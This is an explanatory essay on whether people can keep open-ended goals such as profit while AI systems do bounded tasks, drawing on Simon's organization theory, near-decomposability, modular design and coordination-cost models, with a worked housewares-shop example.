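# Can people keep the open-ended goals while AI does the bounded tasks?

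## The proposal, and how firms turn profit into bounded jobs

One proposal for working alongside capable AI systems is that people keep the open-ended goals, such as a company's profit, while AI systems do jobs that have a clear end. The proposal draws on how companies have long worked. A firm exists largely to make money, and no amount counts as enough, but almost nobody who works there has "make money" as a job. Employees order stock, run the payroll or fix the van. If firms can get open-ended results from people with limited jobs, perhaps people can get them from AI systems with limited jobs. It is less clear whether that arrangement can last, because people are slow and AI systems can increasingly plan, assign and check work too.

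An *unbounded objective* is an aim that never counts as achieved, so more is always better. A *bounded task* is a job with a stated result, limited resources and a stopping point. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), describes tasks as jobs that can be "accomplished and done" with a limited amount of effort. A companion entry, Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, gives a test: a goal is unbounded, however modest it sounds, if for every plan there is another that uses more effort and scores better. "Find the cheapest kettle supplier" is unbounded, since another hour of searching might always turn up a cheaper one. "Find a supplier who will sell kettles for £13 or less, by Thursday" is bounded, since further searching adds nothing once such a supplier is found.

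### A small shop

Suppose the owner of a housewares shop wants to raise profit. Staff can't act on that goal directly, so the owner turns it into standing limits and bounded tasks. One limit is a margin floor: at least 35% of every price must remain after the shop pays the supplier. Another is a stock budget of at most £40,000 for goods on the shelves and in the back room. Staff do two bounded tasks within these limits. Each week they place an order, by noon on Thursday and for no more than £4,000, to refill any line with less than two weeks' stock left. They also draw up a shift rota with two people on the floor at all times, three on Saturdays, using no more than 130 paid hours. The order is finished by Thursday afternoon, regardless of the year's profit.

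Profit is the shop's *top-level objective*, the aim from which its other goals derive. *Decomposition* is breaking that objective into parts, and *integration* is combining the finished parts and repairing the conflicts between them. The *orchestrator* splits the work, assigns the parts and combines the results. In this shop the orchestrator is the owner, but it could be an AI agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal. *MiniCorp* (2026), a paper on a firm staffed by AI agents, describes the usual software version, in which a planner breaks up one goal, starts sub-agents to carry out the pieces and discards the sub-agents when the task ends.

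A person can be the orchestrator on paper without controlling the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. The boss can have the first without the second when a subordinate knows more. If the owner signs the Thursday order after a glance, because only the stock clerk knows which of 300 lines are selling, then the owner has the formal authority and the clerk has most of the real authority. The owner could overrule the clerk, but only by guessing. The paper describes the same pattern at the higher levels of large companies: shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

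### Chains of means and ends

Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics, studied how organizations turn general purposes into particular actions. In his account, each goal is an end for the people below it and a means for the people above it. A shop clerk orders kettles to fill a shelf, and for the owner the full shelf is a means to sales, which are a means to profit. TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, a summary of the theory, notes that people near the top mostly decide what to do, people near the bottom mostly decide how, and different checks apply to each kind of decision. Evidence can settle whether an order will fill the shelf, but only fiat or agreement can settle whether the shop should pursue profit.

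In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, Simon wrote that the task of deciding "pervades the entire administrative organization" and does not stop once somebody has set the general purpose. On his account, people lower in a firm also make decisions, rather than only carrying out those made at the top.

Simon's account of why an owner who wants profit needs a chain at all goes back to a field study of Milwaukee's playgrounds in 1934–35. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the aims, but they argued continually over how much to spend on maintaining the grounds and how much on supervising play. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978) explains that they couldn't follow the textbook economic rule, which was to move money from one to the other until the last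 dollar did equal good in both, because nobody had a measurable relation between dollars and good playgrounds. The two managers' rough ideas of that relation also didn't match. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played with adult guidance, so each judged spending by the subgoal they could see.

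The shop's owner is in the same position. The owner has a hunch about how much profit another £1,000 of stock would bring compared with another Saturday shift, and bases the stock budget and the rota on it.

James March and Simon made the general version of this argument in their 1958 book *Organizations*, under the name *bounded rationality*. According to the summary in *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026), they argued that people have limited attention, memory and ability to compute, so organizations break hard problems into manageable ones, send information to whoever needs it and coordinate through structure. In his Nobel lecture, Simon described some of the habits that follow from these limits. People replace abstract goals with subgoals whose achievement they can observe and measure, divide decisions among specialists, and *satisfice*, which means they take an option that is good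 enough instead of looking for the best. For example, a buyer decides how low a price should be, collects quotes and accepts the first one that meets that standard. The standard changes with experience, rising when good options are plentiful and falling when they are scarce.

*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (Cyert and March, 1963) extends this idea to whole companies, and its detailed model of price and output decisions concerns a department store. In the theory, firms pursue a handful of targets rather than maximizing profit, at least in the short run, and look for changes mainly when they miss a target. The targets can conflict, but managers get by without fully reconciling them because they attend to them one at a time, perhaps margins this month and overstocking the next. Firms can tolerate this because of *organizational slack*, the gap between what a firm achieves and what it could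 achieve. Slack works as a cushion, so a shop that has it can survive months of a slightly wrong rota.

So the profit goal reaches the stock clerk through several intermediate steps. Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, wrote that the profit motive penetrates large organizations "only by indirect means", though he thought these were often highly effective. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, observes that founders will happily hire stock clerks who do not share their goals, because clerks do good work for fair wages and their limited authority keeps them from redirecting the company toward their own ends. This is a large part of the appeal of bounded jobs for AI. An owner who cannot be sure what an AI system would do with an open-ended aim might still trust it with a bounded task such as Thursday's order.

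### What the split leaves over

Suppose the shop buys kettles at £13 and sells them at £20, exactly on the 35% floor. It sells 100 a week and makes £700. Then a rival down the road starts selling the same kettle for £18. At £20 the shop now sells 40 a week and makes £280. At £18 it would sell 90 and make £450, but £5 on an £18 kettle is about 28%, which is under the floor. The clerk orders the right number of kettles, the rota has no gaps and the shop meets every target, but it makes £170 a week less than it would at £18. The floor no longer serves profit, and nobody who has to keep to it is responsible for noticing that.

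So somebody has to notice, and somebody had to pick 35% in the first place. Somebody also has to decide what to do when the clerk wants one big delivery, for the discount, on a day when nobody on the rota is free to unpack it. And somebody has to deal with whatever nobody foresaw, such as a burst pipe, a product recall, or a letter from the council closing the street for six weeks. All of this is the remainder, the work left over after decomposing a goal into a list of tasks.

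Specialists are not especially good at spotting it. In 1958 Simon and a colleague, Dearborn, published a study of how executives read a business-school case about a troubled company. Simon reported that sales and accounting executives found a sales problem, while manufacturing executives found a problem of internal organization. Even a specialist who sees the trouble may be unable to act on it. The agents in *MiniCorp* work under a rule that authority need not follow capability, so one role can hold the data that reveals a problem while another has the power to fix it. In the shop, the clerk is the first to see kettles piling up, but only the owner can lower the floor. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes the general point that delegation requires both dividing the work and assigning responsibility and authority for each piece, which bring accountability for the outcome.

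### Jobs that are only partly bounded

In a human workplace, employees handle much of the remainder themselves, so it never reaches the owner. A model Simon published early in his career helps explain how they come to be in a position to do this.

Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, compared two kinds of contract. In a sales contract, the parties fix a particular service and its price in advance. In an employment contract, they fix a wage and, roughly, the set of tasks the worker will do on the employer's say-so, which Simon called the worker's "area of acceptance". The employer picks a particular task from that set later, once the day's needs are clear.

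Suppose the shop hires a Saturday assistant, and half of all Saturdays are busy. On a busy Saturday, an assistant is worth £150 to the owner at the till and £60 counting stock. On a quiet one, the till is worth £40 and the stock count £120. If the owner must name the job in advance, the till is the better choice, at £95 on average. If the owner can wait and see, the average is £135. Waiting is therefore worth £40 a day, and an assistant who doesn't much mind which job it is will ask for almost no extra pay in return. If the assistant hated stock counts enough to want more than £40 extra for the risk of one, both would be better off with a fixed agreement. Simon's explanation relies on the same two factors: the employer is uncertain about what will be useful, and the worker is fairly indifferent within the range of jobs. His example was a secretary whose employer does not know at the time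 of hiring which letters will need typing. Raith (2021), in *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work*, has since formalized this reasoning together with arguments by the economists Coase and Williamson, and found that either arrangement can produce inefficient results.

The employer is buying a range of possible tasks. Simon's model covers only the orders an employer gives within that range, but employees also do things there that nobody ordered. A shop assistant who sees a leak, for example, moves the stock first and asks afterwards. In his 1991 paper, Simon counted identification, by which employees take on an organization's goals as their own, among the mechanisms that hold organizations together, alongside authority and coordination. Work that nobody ordered doesn't appear on a rota, so an AI system that does exactly what a job's written description says will push some of that work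 up to the people who remain.

Designers can give AI agents a range too. In *MiniCorp*, a role is much closer to a job than to a task, because it consists only of the data an agent looks after and the types of decisions it may propose. It has no prescribed process, no deadline and no rule for when to escalate.

### The proposal and its three conditions

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made an early version of the proposal in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other staffed and led entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage, because they think superior information-processing brings diminishing returns as plans stretch further into an unpredictable future.

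They sort goals by how far ahead one must plan and by whether anyone can judge the product on its own merits, which is not quite the same as sorting them into bounded and unbounded. They count picking shares today to maximize next week's return as a short-term goal, although it would fail Arbital's test. Building a cathedral is the opposite case, a bounded task that may take a century. A reader commenting on the essay objected that long-term programmes matter enormously in science, and that a long-term plan can separate a great software engineer from a good one. The objection seems fair, and it is another sign that jobs involve more than their tasks.

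Other writers have described similar ideas. Arvind Narayanan predicts in *AI Normal Technology* that most tasks in the future will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. Eric Drexler writes about "AI services", which LessWrong defines as systems delivering "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time".

Parts of this division are decades old. An ordinary computer can reorder kettles whenever stock falls to 50, which covers sales of 20 a week for the two weeks a delivery takes, plus a buffer of 10. The computer does the sum, but the owner chose the buffer by weighing lost sales against money tied up in stock, and would keep choosing it under the proposal. Simon reported in 1978 that there was some agreement that formal reordering procedures had significantly reduced American firms' inventories. AI can now take on many more tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven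 Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems passing human expert baselines between 2023 and 2026 on a growing set of bounded, well-specified tasks that people can readily evaluate. It reports that people were still more reliable over long stretches of work, but that the length of task AI completes half the time was doubling roughly every seven months.

Three conditions have to hold for the proposal to work.

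**The work can be split.** The parts must interact strongly within themselves but only weakly with each other, a property Simon called near-decomposability. The shop's rota and kettle order mostly meet this condition, but its prices and kettle order don't, because a price cut changes how many kettles to buy. Splitting the work may also not stay worthwhile. Firms divide work because human minds are limited, and AI eases some of those limits. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that it changes "the economics of attention, search, and coordination". A system that can consider the whole shop at once might do better with fewer divisions. Waites points out that agents built on language models can also take in only so much text at once. That is a good reason for AI agents to divide work among themselves, but not a particular reason for a person to divide it for them.

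**People can do the remainder fast enough.** An owner can read one draft order a week. But if an AI system reprices 300 lines every hour and flags twenty exceptions each time, the owner becomes a *human bottleneck*, a person whose step slows down an otherwise faster process. The owner then either holds up the shop or starts approving exceptions without checking them. Automating the tasks may also enlarge the remainder. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) infers from theory, without measurements, that easier analysis can make it relatively more important to decide what deserves attention and to check that the analysis addresses the right problem. This seems plausible, since a long report written to answer a short question leaves the reader to work out what matters.

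**A system can be less limited than its parts.** Agents for ordering, pricing and hiring might each stop when finished, while an *outer loop*, a repeated process that measures the overall result and uses it to set the next round of tasks, keeps restarting them. For example, a satisficing buyer stops searching when it meets its target price, but if the target then drops every time, there is always another search. Simon himself allowed that satisficing with adjusting standards might, in the long run, be equivalent to optimal choice once the cost of searching is counted. Mateusz, in *Bounded AI might be viable*, distinguishes a model's capabilities from those of the joint system around it, including its tools and monitors, and argues that the joint system's capabilities determine the effects people care about. Arbital also notes that a bounded goal for the whole system does not guarantee that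 every process inside it is bounded.

### What people might keep

"People stay in charge" could describe several different shops. In one, the owner has moved to Portugal and kept the shares. *Ownership* brings the profits, and Aghion and Tirole count it as a source of formal authority because it gives the owner the right to decide how an asset is used. Owning the shop takes almost no time, but it doesn't ensure that the owner has any real authority.

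The owner might also keep the *choice of the top-level objective*. The objective could be profit, profit without selling anything flimsy, or enough profit to keep four people in work. The shop can reach the last of these, so choosing it would make the objective much less open-ended. Choosing the objective takes some thought but comes up rarely.

Most of the remainder is the *day-to-day choice of subgoals*, which covers the margin floor, the stock budget, and whether to match the rival's kettle. These choices need attention every week, so this is where slow human decision-makers are most likely to give way to AI. AI products are already moving into this area. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that turn an agreed goal into tasks for specialist agents, keep track of unfinished work, and resume it without the user repeating the request. One of its examples is Claude Duet, an experimental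 release of October 2026, which continues delegated tasks while the user is away and notifies them when the work is done or needs a decision. The user of such a service still sets the goal, but how many of the smaller choices come back to them depends on what the service treats as needing a decision.

A person could therefore keep their shares and title but lose nearly everything else. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets an interview with Narayanan as describing a near future in which human chief executives can defer to AI on most or all big company decisions. The executives would still have the right to reject the AI's proposals, but by Aghion and Tirole's reasoning they would seldom use it, because a poorly informed boss who rejects a proposal risks choosing something worse.

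## How far work can be split into separate parts

People can hand bounded tasks to AI systems only if the work can be split into such tasks. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the standard account of when complicated things can be split into parts, and of why so many of them, from living cells to governments, consist of parts within parts. Simon illustrates this account with a story about two watchmakers.

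### Hora and Tempus

Hora and Tempus both make fine watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. If he puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

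Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Simon estimated that Tempus would then take about 4,000 times as long per watch, by combining three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), while Tempus has to complete one. This counts against Hora.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about 5, a factor of 20 in Hora's favour.
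- Tempus finishes about 44 attempts in a million, while Hora finishes nine in ten, a factor of roughly 20,000.

Multiplying the last two and dividing by 111 gives about 3,600, which Simon rounded up.

An exact calculation gives a ratio of just under 2,000, about half Simon's figure. Simon counted five parts for every attempt Hora makes, but that is roughly what Hora loses only when the phone interrupts him. Nine in ten of his attempts succeed and use all ten parts. If *p* is the chance of interruption and *q* is 1 − *p*, an attempt at an assembly of *n* parts lasts (1 − *qⁿ*)/*p* parts on average, and it takes an average of 1/*qⁿ* attempts to finish one. Tempus therefore fits about 100 parts per attempt and needs about 23,000 attempts, or 2.3 million parts per watch. Hora averages 9.6 parts per attempt and needs about 123 attempts, or 1,170 parts per watch.

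Simon warned against taking the number seriously, and it depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With one interruption per 1,000 parts, Tempus takes only about 1.5 times as long as Hora. If the phone never rings, Tempus takes about 10% less time, because Hora has 1,110 pieces to fit instead of 1,000. Splitting work adds joins, so it saves time only when something goes wrong often enough to outweigh the extra joining.

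Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations at random would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 500. The dials are equally separate in both cases, but the burglar can finish one and move on only if it clicks. A bounded task needs a similar signal that one piece is right before the rest is done. The shop's stock clerk has one, because anybody can see whether a shelf is full. Whoever sets the kettle price has to wait for the sales figures, which also depend on what the rival does.

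AI agents tend to make more mistakes as the text they have to take into account gets longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models an agent reconciling a ledger one transaction at a time. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the agent has about a 1% chance of getting the first transaction wrong and a 19% chance of getting the hundredth wrong, because it has to take all its earlier work into account. Handing the work to a fresh agent with a short summary brings the chance of error back to near 1%, but each handoff adds about a 2% chance of failure because the summary leaves things out.

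With those numbers, a single agent has roughly a 1 in 50,000 chance of completing 100 transactions without an error, while a chain of twenty agents doing five each has about a 16% chance. For ten transactions, the choice hardly matters, since one agent succeeds 84% of the time and two agents 85%. But if the handoff were ten times as risky, the pair would succeed only 71% of the time, so one agent would be better. The risk of a handoff depends on how much the second agent needs to know about what the first one did, so the case for splitting is weaker when the pieces strongly affect each other.

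### Weak and strong coupling

Simon worked out the mathematics of this with the economist Albert Ando. Their example was a building divided into rooms, with each room divided into cubicles. The outside walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and the cubicle partitions insulate poorly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperature within each room evens out in a few hours, but the rooms still differ from each other. After several days, the whole building is the same temperature.

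A small version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. At every step, a cubicle's new temperature is a weighted average of all four old ones. The table of weights is a matrix made of two pieces:

```
      0.5  0.5   0    0            -1  -1   1   1
      0.5  0.5   0    0            -1  -1   1   1
P  =   0    0   0.5  0.5   +  ε ×   1   1  -1  -1
       0    0   0.5  0.5            1   1  -1  -1
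```

The left-hand piece is *block-diagonal*, meaning that its nonzero entries are all in the two square blocks, so neither room affects the other's temperature. The right-hand piece is the coupling between the rooms, and ε sets its strength. With ε = 0.01, the top row becomes (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01), and each cubicle in room A gets 98% of its new temperature from its own room. With ε = 0.2, the row becomes (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), and 40% comes from the other room.

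| Cubicle | Start | ε = 0.01, after 1 step | ε = 0.01, after 17 steps | ε = 0.2, after 1 step | ε = 0.2, after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 24° | 21.8° | 19.5° | 18° | 17.0° |
| A2 | 20° | 21.8° | 19.5° | 18° | 17.0° |
| B1 | 14° | 12.2° | 14.5° | 16° | 17.0° |
| B2 | 10° | 12.2° | 14.5° | 16° | 17.0° |

Whether the coupling is weak or strong, differences within a room vanish in one step. The difference between the rooms' averages starts at 10° and shrinks by a factor of 1 − 4ε at each step. With weak coupling that factor is 0.96, so the gap takes about 17 steps to halve. With strong coupling it is 0.2, so four-fifths of the gap disappears in the first step, and there is never a period when each room has settled but the two are still separate.

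Ando and Simon (1961) showed in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* that nearly decomposable systems in general behave like a set of independent subsystems plus a slower overall system with one variable for each subsystem. Each subsystem can be analyzed without the others in the short run, and depends on them in the long run only through their totals or averages. In a building, for example, one temperature per room is enough to describe how the rooms affect each other over the long run.

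Weak coupling makes it easier for a slow human manager to keep up. The owner of a shop with weakly coupled departments can occasionally check one figure from each, but would have to check nearly every step if the departments were strongly coupled. How long the owner can wait between checks also depends on how long each step takes. Seventeen weekly orders take about four months, while seventeen hourly price changes take less than a day. So if AI speeds up both the departments and the links between them, the owner has to check more often even if the coupling stays equally weak. Links that still run at the old speed, such as a delivery lorry, would preserve some of the time between checks.

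Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems, like the building, are a tiny fraction of all conceivable ones, but argued that they are common in nature and society, where most things are only weakly connected to most other things. His one large exception was consumption, which is strongly linked to most industries in an economy. Cash is similar in the shop, because stock, wages and repairs all draw on it, so someone has to manage it across all three.

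Later work has been less optimistic. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) showed that the accuracy of the approximation depends on the strongest coupling between groups and on features of the groups themselves, so one strong link can make a split inaccurate. In *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (2020), Yu, Delvenne and colleagues point out that the original theory also requires every group to settle internally faster than influence spreads between groups, and they see little reason to expect this in large, varied networks. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (Yang, 2025) notes that the matrices of real systems usually don't show clean blocks, and proposes sorting the links by strength first and then looking for blocks at each level.

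### Making the parts more separate

Coupling depends partly on design. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways of dividing up a small program that builds an index. One followed the natural order of the work: read the lines, rearrange them, sort them, print them. Every module depended on how the program stored the lines, so changing the storage meant rewriting all of them. Parnas's alternative kept the storage details in one module, which the others called when they needed data. He recommended listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and hiding each one inside a single module.

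Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark extended this idea to whole industries in their 2000 book *Design Rules*. Design rules are the few decisions that everyone must follow, such as how the parts connect. Designers settle them early, and each team can then do as it likes inside its own module. Their main case was IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964 that could run the same programs and use the same printers and disk drives. Separate teams could design a processor or a drive because the rules fixed how the two would connect. Other companies later sold drives that plugged into IBM's machines without having to know how the processors worked. According to *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (2006), such divisions generally have three purposes: to keep complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel, and to leave room for an uncertain future.

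Whoever writes the rules for a modular design, though, must understand the work well enough to decide how the parts will connect before the parts exist. This moves some of the orchestrator's work to the start of the project, when a person working slowly may have time to do it.

People also make tasks separable in everyday ways. Agre and Horswill's *Lifeworld Analysis* lists many: doing different jobs in different places or at different times, keeping the pantry stocked, owning enough bowls that two recipes don't compete for one, and using kettles that whistle. Hospitals sterilize instruments routinely, whether or not a particular patient is at risk, so staff don't have to track every germ. Most of these arrangements cost something. For example, the shop could pay for a locked bay where drivers leave stock overnight. The clerk could then accept a big delivery on any day, regardless of the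 rota.

### Organizations that mirror their products

If a product has separate modules, it seems sensible to give each one its own team. The *mirroring hypothesis* holds that an organization's structure does, or should, match the technical dependencies in its work. People would share a department if the parts they work on interact, and would otherwise rarely need to talk.

*On the Role of Incentives in Evolutionary Approaches to Organizational Design* (Leitner, 2021) describes the evidence for the mirroring hypothesis as mixed. Some studies support it, while others suggest that technical dependencies and the organization shape each other, making it hard to say which mirrors the other. Colfer and Baldwin's 2016 review found mirroring common in firms but far from universal. The clearest exceptions were open collaborative projects, in which scattered contributors with no common employer worked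 on closely connected parts of one design. Digital tools let them see each other's changes as they happened. AI agents can share files in the same way, so a firm may not need to divide agents into departments as strictly as it would divide people.

Leitner also raises a more basic objection: mirroring assumes that somebody knows what the dependencies are, and in practice people often don't.

### Too many parts or too few

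In *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004) simulated what happens when designers misjudge which decisions depend on each other. Each simulated firm has 30 yes-or-no decisions, which fall into five groups of six, with strong interactions within each group and a few weak ones between groups. The designers don't know this, and they divide the decisions into equal modules of a size they choose. In each round, every module's team tries reversing one decision and keeps the change if its own module scores better. The firm's score is an average between 0 and 1, and random choices would score about 0.5.

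After 100 rounds, firms with the correct five modules averaged a score of 0.680, and firms that kept all 30 decisions in one module averaged 0.663. The single-module firms improved slowly because they could try only one change per round, but they reached about 0.685 by round 1,000. Firms with 30 modules of one decision each stalled at around 0.57. Each team kept making changes that helped its own decision and hurt another team's, the other teams responded, and the firm's score went up and down without improving. Small mistakes in the number of modules mattered little, since firms with three or six did about as well as firms with five.

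Ethiraj and Levinthal concluded that designers who are unsure how big to make modules should make them too big rather than too small. The advice reversed only when firms copied whole modules from each other and made no improvements of their own. Ethiraj and Levinthal found it hard to think of real cases of this.

The 30-module result probably overstates the danger for a firm with a competent manager, who could reject changes that help one module but hurt the firm. Nobody in the basic simulation can do that. But the manager would then have to judge how every proposed change affects the whole firm, which splitting the work was supposed to avoid.

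One real example is Intel's Itanium chip, on which as many as 500 people worked. The architects divided the chip's functions among separate teams. When a manager first put the modules together in mid-1996, the result was far too big to manufacture economically, and the modules kept growing as the teams refined them. Intel solved the size problem with a new manufacturing process. Engineers then made small design changes to speed up slow signals, but these disrupted the timing elsewhere, so a change to one module could mean rework for several hundred people. Although each team had a bounded job, its changes affected the chip's size and signal timing, which all the teams had to share.

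The advice to err towards bigger modules is awkward if AI tasks are meant to stay bounded. If the shop gives one AI agent the ordering and another the pricing, the owner has to reconcile the two jobs every time either changes, because they are strongly coupled. Giving both jobs to a single agent removes that work, but it also gives the agent something close to the job of running the kettle business, with much more room to affect profit and a much less obvious stopping point. Where the coupling is strong, a firm will struggle to keep both the AI tasks and the owner's integration work small. The speed of AI agents doesn't solve this problem. In one set of tests that Anchan and Sen cite, adding agents helped on some kinds of task but cut performance by up to 70% on sequential planning.

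### What the integrator has to know

Even when work is split well, somebody has to fit the parts together, and that person needs to understand the parts themselves as well as how they connect. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, studied the control systems of aircraft engines. Engine makers buy much of their equipment and components from specialist suppliers, but the study found that firms relying on many technologies need to "know more than they make", so they have to keep expertise in parts they no longer produce. This is partly because the technologies develop at different speeds, so a part that once fitted well with the others can stop fitting. The parts of an engine also affect each other in ways that nobody predicted when the specifications were written.

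A companion paper, *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001), concludes that deciding to buy a part is separate from deciding to stop understanding it. A firm that treats them as one decision may save money for years, until two suppliers' parts stop working together and none of its employees can explain why.

The owner of a shop staffed by AI agents faces the same choice. The owner can easily hand over the ordering, but telling a good order from a bad one requires knowing which suppliers run late and which products sell in November, and people usually learn this by placing orders. An engine maker can employ engineers to keep up with a technology it doesn't manufacture, but a small shop may find it too expensive to hire people for this purpose. Nothing in the engine studies requires the integrator to be a person. If one AI agent can see every order, price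 and shift, it may have more of the knowledge an integrator needs than the owner does, and by Aghion and Tirole's reasoning it would then tend to gain real authority.

### Discovering the right split

Even a knowledgeable integrator may not know where to divide the work. Ethiraj and Levinthal call modules "guesses about appropriate decompositions", and Itanium's engineers found out which of their guesses were wrong when they tried to assemble the chip. Could a group learn which parts depend on each other as it works, and change the divisions to match?

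Leitner simulated five agents who share 15 decisions and don't know which ones interact. Every 25 rounds they can trade decisions in an auction. The short-sighted strategy is to keep the decisions that bring the highest reward now. The other is to collect decisions that seem to interact, so that each agent's job becomes more self-contained. When each agent's reward depended mostly on how the others did, the short-sighted strategy gave better results, even in the long run.

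One weakness of the tidier strategy is how the agents learn. When an agent changes one decision and the result of another shifts, it infers that the two are linked. But it can observe results only within its own area, so it can't tell when a neighbour's change was the cause. Agents are therefore more likely to learn false links when the work is already badly divided, which is the problem they need to fix. Reorganizing more often doesn't reliably solve this. In *Interactions between the individual and the group level in organizations*, Blanco-Fernandez, Leitner and Rausch (2022) simulated groups whose members learn and whose membership changes, and found that too much learning and turnover together could significantly reduce performance.

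Simon saw a related difficulty in his own argument. He wrote that if important complex systems exist without a parts-within-parts structure, people may largely fail to notice or understand them, because tracking all the interactions would exceed human memory and computation. A manager looking at an organization chart could similarly overlook work that doesn't divide into the parts shown.

In the housewares shop, anyone could guess that kettle prices and kettle orders affect each other. The Saturday rota might also affect returns, for example if two tired people pack more carelessly than three, but that is harder to guess. The rota would still meet its 130-hour limit and the returns desk would still process every refund on time. The only sign of the link would be a slow rise in broken kettles, and people doing either task would have no reason to look for it.

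## Economic models of coordination costs and human bottlenecks

Dividing work among specialists makes each of them better at a smaller job, but somebody then has to fit the jobs together. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992), Becker and Murphy argued that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits specialization before the size of the market does. Adam Smith had thought that market size set the limit.

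In their model, *n* equally able workers split a job into equal parts. Each worker's net output is *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*). The benefit *B* rises with *n*, because people get better at a narrower job, and with *H*, their general knowledge. The cost *C* also rises with *n*, and covers shirking, garbled messages and colleagues who hold up the work to get a bigger share. The team should grow until one more specialist adds as much cost as benefit. This is why most pediatricians don't specialize in a single childhood disease. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several such specialists to find out.

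Suppose each member of a team of *n* people produces *B* = 10√*n*, and each extra teammate adds 1 to everybody's coordination cost. The best team then has 25 members, who each produce 50, spend 25 on coordination and keep 25. If the cost per teammate falls to 0.1, the best team has 2,500 members, who each keep 250. They also each spend 250 on coordination, ten times as much as before, because the lower cost per teammate makes a much larger team worthwhile.

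AI may lower this cost between machines without lowering it between machines and people. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that the obstacles to unlimited growth in firms seem intrinsic to humans, who pass on information slowly and mostly dislike work. AI agents also lose information when they hand work to each other, as Anchan and Sen's model allowed, so their coordination still has a cost. But suppose that cost is 0.1 per teammate between agents and 1 if every message has to go through a person. A firm that insists on the person would be limited to a team of 25 and would give up 225 per member. When all coordination cost 1, sending messages through a person added no cost. The firm can avoid most of the loss by having people only give instructions at the start and check results at the end.

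### Checking only the last step

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model this choice for work that consists of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also run through several steps in a row, with a person checking only the last one, which the paper calls a chain. If the check fails, the AI starts the chain again. The paper gives an example with three steps, where the costs are in units of human time:

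| Step | By hand | Prompting and checking one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected cost with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the first two should go to a person and the third to AI, for a total cost of 35.4. But if AI does all three, each attempt costs only the 4 units for the final check. An attempt succeeds about 26% of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), so the expected cost is 4 ÷ 0.2565, or 15.6. AI therefore gets the second step even though it fails 70% of the time and a person would be cheaper for that step alone. Giving the step to a person would break the chain of AI steps and add another point where someone has to do or check work.

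This result depends on the final check revealing mistakes made anywhere in the chain and taking no longer than checking the last step alone. If the final check took about 9 units instead of 4, the saving over the 35.4 arrangement would disappear. In one of the paper's examples, a data scientist has AI fetch data, analyze it and draft a report. A well-written report based on the wrong data might take much longer to check than the model assumes.

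The order of the steps also matters. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, the firm uses no AI and the job costs 28. If the two steps AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both and the cost falls to about 24. So a person's step may be safe from automation only because of the steps next to it.

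Steps can also switch to AI suddenly. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until a measure of AI quality reaches 0.5, and then uses it only for the easy step. The harder step stays manual until the measure reaches about 0.92, when the firm chains the two steps and the remaining manual work disappears.

Demirer and colleagues found signs of chaining in data on how people use AI. Steps done by AI were next to each other more often than expected by chance, and AI was more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also did the neighbouring ones. For many occupations, a language model had to supply the order of the steps, but the clustering also appeared in business processes that practitioners had put in order. The data fit the economic model, but they can't show that firms skipped the intermediate checks for the reason proposed in it.

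### What a hundredfold speed-up leaves

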